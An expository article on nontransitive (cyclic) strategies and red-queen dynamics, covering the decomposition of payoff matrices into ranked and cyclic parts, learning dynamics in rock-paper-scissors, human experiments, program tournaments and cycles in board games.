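# Nontransitive strategies and red-queen dynamics among adaptive adversaries

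## Strategies that beat each other in a circle: the basic ideas

Strategies are nontransitive when they beat one another in a circle, so that A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Rock-paper-scissors is the standard example, and researchers have found similar loops among bacteria, lizards and Go programs. No strategy in such a loop is best against everyone. A defence against one opponent can create a weakness to another, and competitors who keep adapting to each other may cycle through strategies, always beating the last opponent but never getting better overall. This kind of continual adaptation, which brings no lasting gain in relative standing, is called red-queen dynamics.

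Hardly any real contest is purely cyclic. For example, a chess grandmaster beats a beginner whatever style either of them plays. We can therefore ask how much of a given contest is cyclic, and whether long adaptation has improved the players' strategies or only changed them. Answering both questions requires a few ideas from game theory, the mathematical study of contests.

### Payoffs, best responses and equilibrium

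A strategy is a complete rule for how to act in a contest. For a chess player it would fix a reply to every position that could come up; for a living thing it is an inherited way of competing, such as releasing a poison. A trained computer program counts as a strategy too. A payoff matrix is a table of what each strategy gains or loses against each other strategy. If the loser of a round of rock-paper-scissors pays the winner one point, the table looks like this, with each row giving the gains of the strategy on the left:

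| | rock | paper | scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| **rock** | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| **paper** | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **scissors** | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The game is zero-sum, so one player gains exactly what the other loses. Each entry A_ij, the payoff of strategy i against strategy j, therefore equals −A_ji.

A best response is the strategy that earns most against a given opponent or mix of opponents. Paper, for example, is the best response to rock. A mixed strategy picks among strategies at random with fixed probabilities. If a player throws rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, paper earns ½ − ¼ = ¼ of a point per round against them, while rock earns nothing and scissors loses ¼, so paper is again the best response. Someone who always throws paper against this player is an exploiter, meaning an opponent adapted to beat one particular strategy, whatever its strength against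 others. This exploiter would lose every round to scissors, so its success is evidence of a weakness in the target but little evidence of general ability.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, where no player can gain by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is for both players to choose at random, throwing each shape a third of the time. Every reply to this mix earns zero on average, so neither player can gain by switching. The mix is safe, but it earns only zero on average even against an opponent who always throws rock.

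### Splitting a contest into a ranking and a loop

Most payoff matrices contain some ranking and some circling, and a short calculation separates them. Give each of the n strategies a rating equal to its average payoff against the whole set, itself included:

r_i = (1/n) Σ_j A_ij

The transitive component is the table that the ratings alone would produce, with entries r_i − r_j. The cyclic component is what remains after subtracting it from the original matrix. Each row of the cyclic component averages to zero, so a strategy's gains against some opponents in that component equal its losses against others. The two components are orthogonal, so the sums of their squared entries add up to the sum of squared entries in the original matrix. We can therefore calculate what share of a contest is cyclic.

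Two small games illustrate the method. In the "loop", a beats b by 4, b beats c by 4, and c beats a by 1, which gives a, b and c ratings of 1, 0 and −1. The "ladder" is the same except that a beats c by 5, and the ratings become 3, 0 and −3.

| Game | Pair | Margin | Rating difference | Cyclic remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop | a over b | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Loop | b over c | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Loop | c over a | 1 | −2 | 3 |
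| Ladder | a over b | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Ladder | b over c | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Ladder | c over a | −5 | −6 | 1 |

If we count each pair once and square the margins, the loop has 16 + 16 + 1 = 33 units of squared payoff, and the cyclic part accounts for 27 of them, or 82 percent. The ladder has 57 units, and the cyclic part accounts for 3 of them, or about 5 percent.

With three strategies, the cyclic remainder is the same for every pair and equals one third of the sum of the margins taken round the circle. A loop appears only when this remainder is larger than every rating gap it runs against. In the loop, c's remainder of 3 against a exceeds its rating deficit of 2. In the ladder, a remainder of 1 is too small to overcome a deficit of 6. Zwicker (1991), in *The voters' paradox, spin, and the Borda count*, worked out how rating gaps mask the remainder in elections, where majorities can prefer x to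 y, y to z, and z to x. Even one voter's ranking of three candidates contains a cyclic remainder of a third of a vote, masked by the ranking. If three voters hold the rankings x-y-z, y-z-x and z-x-y, their ratings cancel out, the thirds add up, and the majority preferences form a loop.

The ratings are a poor guide to play when the cyclic part is large. At the equilibrium of the loop, each player uses a and c four times in nine each and b once in nine, so the lowest-rated strategy is used four times as often as the one rated just above it. In the ladder, both players always use a.

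The same trouble affects Elo ratings, which chess federations use, because Elo predicts a result only from the difference between two players' ratings. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) points out that rock, paper and scissors all get the same Elo rating, so the forecast for paper against rock is even odds, although paper always wins. The paper also reports a cycle among three Go programs. A version of AlphaGo that relied on its value network, which estimates who is ahead, beat a version that relied on its policy network, which proposes moves, in 70 percent of games. The policy version beat another program, Zen, every time, and Zen beat the value version in 60 percent of games. Elo ratings predicted the wrong likely winner in two of the three pairings. Adding two more numbers per player to capture the cyclic part made all three predictions correct.

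### What the cyclic share does not measure

The ladder has no loop, despite its 5 percent cyclic component: a beats b, b beats c, and a beats c. That component arises because the margins do not add. Two steps of 4 would make 8, but a beats c by only 5. *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) distinguishes transitive games, which have no loops, from additive ones. "Nontransitive" means that somewhere A beats B and B beats C but A does not beat C, and a nonzero cyclic component does not establish that. Average ratings can even put players in the wrong order when there is no loop. If one player beats both rivals by 1, and the second beats the third by 6, the second player gets the top rating, 5/3 against 2/3, despite losing to the first. Bertrand and colleagues found a family of games in which Elo makes this mistake.

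A strategy's rating also depends on which other strategies are in the set. Adding a second copy of c to the loop lowers a's rating from 1 to 0.5 and raises b's from 0 to 1, so b overtakes a although no strategy has changed. Klimenko (2015), in *Intransitivity in Theory and in the Real World*, shows that whenever a set contains a loop, the order of at least two members depends on which opponents the average includes. A figure such as "80 percent cyclic" therefore describes a particular collection of strategies. The figure also depends on the units, because analysts can enter results as win probabilities or as log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of winning to the chance of losing), and margins that add on one scale need not add on the other.

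Luck alone will also produce apparent loops when each pair plays few matches, and Strang, Abbott and Thomas (2020), in *The Network HHD*, show that filling in missing results at random makes a tournament look more cyclic than it is. They also show that, in a simple model where traits decide results, the cyclic share falls as A's performance against B becomes a better predictor of A's performance against C. This is intuitive, because general skill carries over from one opponent to the next while a specialised trick does not.

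### Where the decomposition comes from

Electrical engineers use the same algebra to split the current in a circuit, and Zwicker borrowed it from them for votes. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) introduced the general method for rankings in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*. It is now called HodgeRank, after a branch of geometry called Hodge theory. They wanted to rank things like films or online sellers from scores that are mostly missing. They choose the ratings that fit the pairwise comparisons with the least squared error, which reduces to the row average when the data are complete, and treat the leftover as a "certificate of reliability". The ranking sums up the data well if the leftover is small, but no ranking does if it is large.

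Jiang and colleagues also distinguish short loops from long ones. Diners' collective preferences might form one loop among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, and another among caviar, foie gras and truffles, while nearly all diners prefer anything in the second group to anything in the first. A ranking of all six foods would then be reliable in placing the second group above the first, but its order within each group would be meaningless.

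In *Flows and Decompositions of Games*, Candogan, Menache and colleagues (2010) extended this mathematics to general games, including those with many players and those that are not zero-sum. They draw a network in which each point is a combination of strategies, one for each player, and each arrow shows what a player would gain by changing strategy alone. The arrows form a flow that can be split into two parts. In the potential part, any player's improvement raises a single quantity, called the potential. The harmonic part runs in circles, and rock-paper-scissors has only this part. A game with only a potential part always has an equilibrium in which nobody randomizes, while a purely harmonic game almost never does. Mixing all strategies equally is always an equilibrium in a purely harmonic game. *Characterizing the Convergence of Game Dynamics via Potentialness* (2025) uses the relative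 size of the potential part to study when the strategies of players who learn from experience converge.

Balduzzi and co-workers applied the split to computer programs, first to compare them and then to train them. More recently, *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) applied it to people's choices between a language model's answers, on the hypothesis that general quality produces the ranking while matters of style, such as brevity, produce the loops.

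### Convergence, arms races and cycling

Suppose now that the competitors adapt, each switching to a best response to whatever the other did last. In the ladder, a is the best response to a, b and c, so both competitors switch to a and stay there. They have converged, meaning that neither can do better by changing again. Competitors can also converge on a mixed equilibrium, but whether they do depends on the rule by which players or populations change. One such rule is replicator dynamics, in which a strategy's share of the population grows when its payoff is above the population average.

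If strategies can be ranked from weakest to strongest, and there is always a stronger one to discover, the result is an arms race. Later versions beat all earlier opponents, so ability accumulates. Biologists see this where a single scale decides the outcome, as when the length of a weevil's snout is matched against the thickness of the camellia fruit wall it bores through. *Running with the Red Queen* (Brockhurst, Chapman and colleagues, 2014) lists several ways an arms race can end. The two sides may reach a stable balance, one may go extinct, or the extreme traits may become such a burden that both sides evolve less extreme ones and the escalation starts over.

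In the loop, the best response to a is c, the best response to c is b, and the best response to b is a. A player who keeps switching to the best response wins each time but is back at the start after three switches, which is called cycling. Its biological form is fluctuating selection, in which the favoured type keeps changing and old types can return. Negative frequency dependence usually drives it, meaning that a strategy does worse the more common it is. *How long do Red Queen dynamics survive under genetic drift* describes the mechanism for parasites and their hosts. Parasites adapt to the most common type of host, a rare type escapes them and multiplies, and once it is common the parasites adapt to it in turn.

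Cycling is a practical problem for self-play, in which a program trains against current or past copies of itself. In the simplest form, each new version trains only against the latest one. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) point out in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* that this assumes a version that beats its immediate predecessor also beats all earlier versions. That is true in a transitive game but not when strategies beat each other in a loop, where the program can forget how to beat opponents it once handled, as *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes. The usual remedy is population-based training, in which the program faces a maintained collection of different opponents. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey of AI systems that improve themselves, recommends testing against a similar range of opponents, because skill from self-play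 can fail when the opponents change.

To a participant, an arms race and a cycle can look identical, because in both of them each newcomer beats its predecessor. Testing the newest version against older opponents can tell them apart. If it beats all of them, ability has accumulated; if it loses to some that its ancestors beat, at least part of the apparent progress was circular. Biologists do this with stored samples and call it a time-shift experiment, which *The potential for arms race and Red Queen coevolution* describes as the most direct test.

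The phrase "red queen" comes from Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* (1871), in which Alice runs with the Red Queen until she is out of breath, finds herself under the same tree, and learns that in this country it takes "all the running you can do, to keep in the same place". In 1973 the biologist Leigh Van Valen borrowed the image for the hypothesis that species must keep evolving just to survive alongside other evolving species. According to *Eco-evolutionary Red Queen dynamics regulate biodiversity in a metabolite-driven microbial system*, readers at first took the running to mean endless escalation, and the term later came to cover oscillation as well. Some biologists now use it only for oscillation and contrast it with arms races. Escalation and oscillation can both leave opponents with the same relative standing. In an evenly matched arms race, both sides improve but stay level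 with each other, and only a match against an old opponent would show how much they have improved.

Some writers argue that competition makes agents coherent, in the decision-theoretic sense that their preferences and beliefs can be represented as maximizing expected utility. A rival can exploit an agent with inconsistent preferences through a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it worse off by its own standards. Agents under such attack would have to fix their inconsistencies or lose out, so in the long run they would come to look like expected-utility maximizers. This argument works only if the competitive pressure accumulates, as it does in an arms race. If adversaries instead cycle through strategies, a change that protects an agent from today's opponent may hurt it against tomorrow's, and it is doubtful that the fixes accumulate. Cycling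 is not itself a sign of incoherence, however, since a player who switches from rock to paper to scissors as the opponents change may have the same goal throughout, which is to win.

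## Rock-paper-scissors: equations, learning rules and laboratory experiments

Payoffs and the way competitors adapt determine whether they settle on a mixed equilibrium or keep circling it. Rock-paper-scissors is simple enough to work this out exactly for a population. Researchers have also studied the game with learning algorithms, students playing for money and programs written for tournaments.

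### The replicator equation for rock-paper-scissors

Let a win pay a, a loss −b and a tie 0, with a and b both positive. Imagine a large population whose members each always throw the same shape, and let x, y and z be the shares throwing rock, paper and scissors. Rock beats the share z and loses to the share y, so the average payoffs are:

- rock: az − by
- paper: ax − bz
- scissors: ay − bx

The population's average payoff is (a − b)q, where q = xy + yz + zx, because two random members throw different shapes with probability 2q, and each such meeting gives the winner a and the loser −b.

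Under replicator dynamics, each share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population average. For rock, writing x′ for the rate of change of x:

x′ = x[az − by − (a − b)q]

Suppose a = b = 1 and half the population plays rock, a quarter plays paper and a quarter plays scissors. Paper earns ¼, scissors loses ¼ and rock breaks even. Paper's share therefore grows at 25 percent per unit of time, mostly at the expense of scissors. Once paper is common, scissors starts to profit, and later rock does, so the shares cycle.

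The product xyz tells us whether the circle widens or narrows. It equals 1/27 when the shares are equal and falls to 0 when any shape dies out. Its growth rate is the sum of the three shares' growth rates, which simplifies to

(xyz)′ / xyz = (a − b)(1 − 3q) = ½(a − b)[(x − y)² + (y − z)² + (z − x)²]

The squares add up to something positive unless all three shares are equal, so the sign of a − b decides what happens.

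| Payoffs | Product of the shares | Path of the population |
|---|---|---|
| a > b | rises towards 1/27 | spirals inward to equal shares |
| a = b | stays constant | follows a closed loop |
| a < b | falls towards 0 | spirals outward to the edges |

If a win pays 2 and a loss costs 1, for example, a population near the centre loses about 70 percent of its remaining distance from equilibrium on each turn. If the payoffs are the other way round, the population spends longer and longer with nearly everyone throwing the same shape. In a finite population one shape will then probably die out by chance, and the shape it used to beat takes over. (All this assumes that each member throws only one shape. Whether selection favours a player who mixes is a separate question.)

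The middle case needs an exact balance between wins and losses, but the cycling survives at least one natural complication. *Cycles in Zero-Sum Differential Games and Biological Diversity* (Mai, Mihail and colleagues, 2018) studies a version in which the payoffs shift in favour of whichever species is rare. It identifies another conserved quantity, which combines the shares with the state of the environment, and proves that almost every starting point leads to a path that keeps returning close to where it began. No species dies out, and the shares never settle at fixed values.

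### Why averages can settle while play does not

When a = b, the growth rate of rock is a(z − y). Over a period of length T, the logarithm of x therefore changes by aT(z̄ − ȳ), where z̄ and ȳ are the average shares of scissors and paper. On a closed loop the logarithm of x stays within fixed limits, so z̄ − ȳ approaches zero as T grows. The same argument applies to the other two shapes, so each share averages exactly one third in the long run.

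The long-run average frequencies in such a population therefore equal those of the Nash equilibrium, although the population is never at the equilibrium. Anyone who checks only these averages will miss the cycle. The argument fails for outward spirals because the logarithms are unbounded, and the averages can converge to a different point or not converge.

### Learning rules that keep cycling

The oldest learning rule for games is fictitious play, in which each player counts the opponent's past moves and plays the best response to that record. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) traces it to work by Brown and Robinson in 1951, which showed that it converges in zero-sum games. In rock-paper-scissors, this means that the overall frequency of each throw approaches a third, although the throws themselves come in runs. A player facing a record heavy in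 rock throws paper every round until the opponent's replies have shifted the balance, and then changes to another shape. These runs get longer as the game goes on, because one more round makes less difference to a long record.

Most modern learning algorithms are designed to keep regret low, meaning the average amount by which a player falls short of the best single strategy in hindsight. In a standard family of methods called "follow the regularized leader", the player adds up what each strategy would have earned so far and chooses the mix that maximizes this total minus a penalty for extreme mixes. One choice of penalty gives the replicator equation, so the population shares on the previous pages can also be read as a single player's changing probabilities. Another gives a form of gradient learning, in which the player keeps shifting the mix in the direction that raises the payoff fastest.

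In continuous time, the regret of these methods shrinks in proportion to 1/t, whatever the opponent does. But Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017) proved in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* that two such learners facing each other in a zero-sum game generally do not reach equilibrium. If the game has an equilibrium that uses every strategy, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, even when the two players use different penalties.

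Their proof has two parts. The first tracks how far each strategy's running total is ahead of or behind the others. Measured this way, a cloud of possible starting points keeps its volume as play proceeds, so it cannot shrink to a single point. The second uses a conserved quantity that keeps play away from the edges. For the replicator equation in rock-paper-scissors, this quantity amounts to the product of all six probabilities, three for each player. *Multi-Agent Learning in Network Zero-Sum Games is a Hamiltonian System* (2019) interprets it as an energy that corresponds to total distance from equilibrium and stays constant, like the energy of a frictionless pendulum.

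If the equilibrium leaves some strategies out, the learners abandon those strategies and cycle among the rest. They converge only if the game has a single equilibrium in which nobody randomizes. The "ladder" from the first section is such a game, so the learners would settle there, but the same algorithm would circle forever in the "loop."

Real algorithms move in steps, which turns the closed loop of rock-paper-scissors with a = b into an outward spiral. Multiplicative weights, the step-by-step version of the replicator equation, multiplies each share by the exponential of its payoff and then rescales the shares to add up to 1. When a = b, the three payoffs sum to zero, so the multiplications leave the product of the shares unchanged. The rescaling then reduces the product, which moves the shares outward, unless they are all equal. For example, a single step from shares of ½, ¼ and ¼ with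 a = b = 1 cuts the product by about 4.6 percent.

Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2025), in *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, compared three step-by-step models that all approach the replicator equation as the steps get smaller. They found that the models can behave very differently even in games with two strategies, with outcomes ranging from convergence to chaos. *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy* (2026) describes replicator play that remains chaotic even though its time average converges exactly to the equilibrium.

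### Can any rule converge in every game?

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, proved that no learning rule in a very general class can converge to equilibrium in every game. The class contains rules that are deterministic and continuous and that leave players where they are once they reach an equilibrium. A rule counts as convergent if some quantity falls steadily along every path until play reaches an equilibrium, and has the same value at all equilibria that are connected to one another.

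Their counterexample is a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibria form a closed ring. The space of all pairs of mixed strategies is a solid block with no hole. A convergent rule would continuously squeeze this block into a thin tube around the ring. Like the ring, the tube has a hole in the middle, and continuous squeezing cannot create one, so no such rule exists.

The theorem is striking, but it does not apply to every game or learning rule. Ordinary rock-paper-scissors has only one equilibrium and is not a counterexample. A ring of equilibria requires exact coincidences among a game's payoffs, which almost all games lack. For games without such coincidences, Milionis and colleagues give a convergent rule, which is to pick an equilibrium and move straight towards it. The players must already have found the equilibrium to use this rule. The theorem also does not cover rules that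 involve chance, since a player who keeps jumping to random points will eventually land near an equilibrium. But settling for approximate equilibria does not always help. The 2022 version of the work shows that the problem persists for errors of up to about 0.09 when payoffs run from 0 to 1, and that it then affects a range of games around the counterexample.

The remaining obstacle in ordinary games seems to be computation. In *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026), Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras conjecture that if players could efficiently compute each step of a rule that converges in every game, they could also compute equilibria efficiently, which most computer scientists think is impossible. They prove partial results for two families of rules, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard. The general conjecture is open and may be difficult to settle,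 because a rule whose steps are easy to compute might still need exponentially many of them. *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* (2026) extends the topological part of this work to a weaker kind of equilibrium.

### Rules that do converge in zero-sum games

In zero-sum games, modest changes to gradient learning are enough to make it converge to equilibrium. In a very simple cyclic contest, one player picks a number u and the other picks v. The first wants the product uv to be large, and the second wants it to be small. At equilibrium, both choose zero. If both follow the gradient in steps of size s, each step multiplies the square of their distance from equilibrium by 1 + s², so they spiral outward. In the extra-gradient method, each player takes a trial step, finds the gradient there, and applies it from the original position. The multiplier becomes 1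 − s² + s⁴. With steps of 0.1, the squared distance shrinks by about 1 percent per step instead of growing by 1 percent.

Optimistic methods have a similar effect without the trial step, because they use the last two rounds to anticipate the next one. Regularized methods penalize players for straying from a reference mix, which damps the oscillations. The penalty also moves the resting point slightly away from the true equilibrium, so designers have to reduce it over time or keep updating the reference.

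A method that is guaranteed to converge eventually may still converge slowly. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (Shi, Xie and Li, 2025) measured how far several methods ended up from equilibrium, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a statistical distance that is zero for a perfect match. With three strategies, an optimistic gradient method reached 0.000005 and fictitious play 0.00002, while a plain evolutionary search ended at 0.088, further away than it had started. With 100 strategies, the optimistic method made no measurable progress within the allotted budget. The paper's own method, which keeps testing newcomers against a stored individual from an earlier generation, cut the initial distance by more than half.

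### Experiments with people

Until about 2010 there was little evidence on whether people's choices cycle in rock-paper-scissors games. In *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2013) found only three earlier experiments on games of this type, two of which reported no cycles. Earlier work had used only separate rounds, in which everyone chooses at once. Cason and colleagues added continuous-time play and kept separate rounds for comparison.

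Students at Purdue and Santa Cruz played in groups of eight, in 11 sessions of 25 three-minute periods. Each player's payoff depended on the average mix of the whole group. A coloured triangle on the screen showed what every possible mix would currently earn, and players clicked on the mix they wanted. In some periods they could change their choice at any time, and their mix moved to the new one either instantly or gradually. In others they chose in 20 separate rounds.

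The game had a stable and an unstable version. In the stable version, the three possible wins earned 60, 60 and 30 points more than a tie, and the three possible losses earned 12, 12 and 6 points less. The unstable version swapped the two sets of numbers. In both versions, the equilibrium is to play rock and paper a quarter of the time each and scissors half the time, and the equilibrium payoff is 48. Classical theory therefore predicts the same behaviour in both. But if players keep moving towards the best response, play should converge to the equilibrium in the stable version and approach a fixed triangular cycle in the unstable one, with a time average that differs from the equilibrium.

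| | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 48 |
| Average of the predicted cycle (unstable game) | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 51.1 |
| Observed, stable game, instant adjustment | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 47.6 |
| Observed, unstable game, instant adjustment | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 49.8 |

Players in continuous time cycled, completing about ten turns in a typical period of gradual adjustment. When the experimenters reversed the order in which the strategies beat each other, the cycles reversed too. The cycles were larger in the unstable game, as predicted, but smaller than the theoretical triangle. In the stable game, they shrank over time in all 12 continuous-time blocks of periods but, surprisingly, never died out. Play was still typically about 0.1 away from equilibrium at the end. Cason and colleagues suggest that people choose best responses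 imprecisely and in steps large enough to overshoot.

Players of the unstable game also earned more than the equilibrium payoff. This follows from the formula for the average payoff, (a − b)q. When losses are larger than wins, the average payoff is lowest when the three strategies are played equally often. It rises when more players choose the same strategy and tie, as happens when the group cycles.

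Cason and colleagues found no significant cycles in the stable game when it was played in separate rounds. *A Comment on "Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game"* (2013) argues that their method of counting cycles contained two mathematical mistakes and that a corrected count shows significant cycles in all the treatments with separate rounds.

A larger experiment in China supports the critics' view. In *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014) divided 360 students at Zhejiang University into 60 groups of six, and each group played 300 rounds in randomly drawn pairs. Players saw only their own result and their opponent's move. They earned 1 point for a tie, nothing for a loss, and 1.1, 2, 4, 9 or 100 points for a win, depending on the group. A loss is worth 1 point less than a tie, so the equilibrium is unstable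 when a win is worth less than 2 points and stable when it is worth more.

On average the students threw rock 36 percent of the time, paper 33 percent and scissors 32 percent, which is close to equilibrium. But the groups drifted from slightly too much rock to slightly too much paper, then scissors, then rock again. Mean speeds ranged from 0.018 to 0.031 turns per round, or one full turn every 32 to 56 rounds. The rotation was statistically significant at every payoff level, and slightly faster in the second half than in the first. Still, the tendency was weak and the data were noisy, and 11 of the 59 groups analysed rotated the other way on net.

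The rotation seems to come from how people react to winning and losing. Winners tended to repeat their move. Losers, except at the lowest payoff, tended to switch to the move that would have beaten their opponent's last one. If a group plays too much rock, its paper players win and stay with paper, while its scissors players lose to rock and switch to paper, so paper becomes more common. A simple model that Wang and colleagues built from the measured reaction probabilities gave speeds of 0.017 to 0.035 turns per round, close to the observed speeds. A model in which players consider only their own last move predicted almost no rotation.

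They also calculated that if everyone adopted a well-chosen set of reactions, players would earn about 10 percent more than in equilibrium play when wins pay a lot, because there would be fewer ties. Such an arrangement probably wouldn't last among players free to deviate, because predictable reactions can be exploited. For example, a player who has just won with rock can expect the loser to try paper, and should switch to scissors. In *Human Social Cycling Spectrum*, Wang and Yao (2021) later found rotation in data from six experiments on a zero-sum game with four strategies per player, so the pattern is not limited to rock-paper-scissors.

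### Tournaments of programs

When programs play repeated rock-paper-scissors against each other, the point is to predict the opponent. A strategy chooses every move in a long match and can use everything the opponent has done so far.

Darse Billings ran two competitions for rock-paper-scissors programs in the early 2000s. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) uses 43 of the programs to test learning agents. Matches last 1,000 throws. Some of the programs are deliberately weak, such as one that always throws rock and another that follows the digits of pi. Iocaine Powder, which won the first competition, makes several predictions of the opponent's next move. For each prediction, it considers a direct counter and deeper ones in case the opponent is trying to outguess it. It then uses whichever approach would have done best so far.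 Greenberg, which won the second competition, added better predictors.

Lanctot and colleagues scored each player on its average winnings against the pool and on its average loss to the pool member that did best against it.

| Player | Average winnings per match | Loss to worst opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 288 | 4 |
| Agent trained against the pool | 258 | 11 |
| Iocaine Powder | 255 | 5 |
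| Phasenbott | 232 | 112 |
| Language model (Chinchilla 70B) | 201 | 46 |
| Random play | 0 | 9 |
| Always rock | −610 | 1,000 |

The loss of 9 for random play is noise from picking the worst of many estimates. Phasenbott had the third-highest winnings among the original programs but dropped to seventh once Lanctot and colleagues subtracted each program's worst loss. R-NaD, a convergent regularized learning method, averaged between −10 and 5. It had learned something close to equilibrium play, which earns about zero against any opponent.

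Although a single throw is purely cyclic, long matches have a strong transitive component. Against every opponent in the pool, Greenberg did better than five of the other programs did. Skill at prediction also carries over to new players to some extent. Lanctot and colleagues trained a neural network on games among 30 of the programs, and the network predicted moves in games among the other 13 with 56 percent accuracy, compared with 33 percent for random guessing. But a program whose worst loss within the pool is small can still lose heavily to an opponent outside it. Any deterministic program would lose all 1,000 throws to an exploiter that contained a copy of it.

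A more recent benchmark, *Population-dependent agent performance in non-transitive games* (2026), ran 54 agents of 18 types through 500-round matches, repeated with 10 random seeds. Neural networks with a running memory generally did best, mainly by exploiting predictable opponents. The rankings from two pools of opponents had a correlation of only 0.65, and the top method differed between them. The payoff matrix also contained 177 loops of three, but that number is hard to interpret without knowing how many triples it came from. It would be less than 1 percent of the 24,804 triples of 54 agents, but 22 percent of the 816 triples of 18 types. A tournament decided by coin flips would average 25 percent.

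Rankings shift, as the ratings in the "loop" did, because each score is an average over the programs that enter. Suppose a specialist beats one weak program by 1,000 points and loses to every other program by 100. In a pool with the weak program and nine others, the specialist averages +10 per match. If ten more programs that beat it by 100 enter, its average falls to −45. A random player averages 0 against both pools, so it ranks below the specialist in the first and above it in the second.

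## Board games: how much of the strategy space is cyclic

Practice at chess or Go improves a player's results against nearly everyone, so these games must have a large transitive component. They also have a cyclic component, because some styles and openings do well against some opponents and badly against others. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel et al., 2020) proposes that the balance between the two components depends on the players' skill.

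"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" argues from what makes a game enjoyable. Players want to feel that they are improving, which requires a ranking, and they want a variety of styles to choose from, which produces cycles. Among middling players, a style can beat one opponent and lose to another of the same strength. Strong players can cope with most styles, so cycles should become rarer towards the top. They should also be rare at the very bottom, because few strategies lose to everyone. If height represents strength and width represents the amount of cycling, the game is shaped like a spinning top.

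For games like chess and Go, part of this follows from theory. The players take turns and can see the whole board, and in any such game at least one strategy never loses a two-game match in which the players swap sides. A strategy that never loses cannot belong to a loop. The theory doesn't establish how quickly loops become rarer as play approaches perfection, or whether they are most common at intermediate skill levels.

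### Nash clustering

Czarnecki and colleagues measure the width by repeatedly solving the game to sort strategies into groups. Here is an invented game with six strategies, where 1 means the strategy on the left wins and −1 means it loses.

| | Ace | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Trick | Dud |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ace** | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Rock** | −1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| **Paper** | −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
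| **Scissors** | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Trick** | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Dud** | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Ace beats everything, so both players choose it at equilibrium, and it forms the first cluster alone. Once Ace is removed, both players mix Rock, Paper and Scissors equally at the new equilibrium. Trick beats Rock but loses to the other two, so it averages −1/3 against this mix and is not played. Dud is not played either, so the second cluster is Rock, Paper and Scissors. Of the two strategies left, Trick beats Dud, so each forms its own cluster. From strongest to weakest, the cluster sizes are 1, 3, 1 and 1.

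The clusters are ordered by strength, and their size is meant to measure the amount of cycling. A member of a higher cluster can lose to a member of a lower one, as Rock does to Trick. But Czarnecki and colleagues prove that the higher cluster at least breaks even when each side plays the best mix of its own cluster's strategies. They also prove that any strategy that beats every member of a cluster must come from a higher one. In the example, only Ace beats all of Rock, Paper and Scissors.

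Cluster size can understate or overstate cycling. Trick is alone in its cluster, yet it belongs to a loop: it beats Rock, Rock beats Scissors, and Scissors beats Trick. Ties can cause an overstatement because, when a game has several equilibria, the method uses the one that spreads its weight most evenly. Perfect tic-tac-toe strategies always draw with each other, so they can share a large cluster without forming any loop. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that using this equilibrium can make the upper part of the shape heavier than necessary. Counting loops of three strategies directly avoids both errors.

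### The proof that long loops exist

Czarnecki and colleagues also prove that ordinary games contain extremely long loops. They do this by constructing strategies that use their opening moves to send messages. A player with eight legal moves, for instance, can send any of eight messages by choosing among them, which is three bits of information. For tic-tac-toe the construction goes like this:

1. Number 47 strategies and write down any table of wins, draws and losses among them.
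2. Have each strategy use its first moves to signal its own number, in a code they all share.
3. Once both players know both numbers, have each look up the result in the table.
4. Have both follow a prearranged series of moves that leads to that result. The loser cooperates.

This works as long as a win and a loss are both still possible when the messages are complete. In tic-tac-toe, each player can send 5.58 bits while both results are still possible. Since 2^5.58 is just under 48, for every possible 47 × 47 table there is a set of 47 strategies that produces it. Rock-paper-scissors players can't send any messages, because the first throw decides the result.

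In Go, each player fills one half of the board, which has 180 points, and leaves the centre point empty. Each player encodes a message in the order they place their stones. There are 180! possible orders, so each player can send about 1,000 bits. After 360 moves the board always looks the same. Black then either resigns or plays the centre point and goes on to win, depending on the result given in the table. Go therefore contains a loop of at least 2^1000 strategies. For fast video games, where players can signal with tiny movements, the same reasoning gives at least 36,000 bits in ten minutes.

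People play Go to win, but these strategies spend the whole game placing stones in a coded order, and half the time they then lose on purpose. Czarnecki and colleagues place them in the wide middle of the spinning top because they are designed neither to win nor to lose.

The theorem doesn't show how common loops are among strategies that people or programs actually use. It applies to every table of results, including one with no loops, so tic-tac-toe also contains 47 strategies in a perfect ranking. Even the long loops are less cyclic than they sound. Czarnecki and colleagues build them from a table in which each strategy beats all the earlier ones, except that the last loses to the first. With 47 strategies, this is a perfect ranking with one result out of 1,081 reversed.

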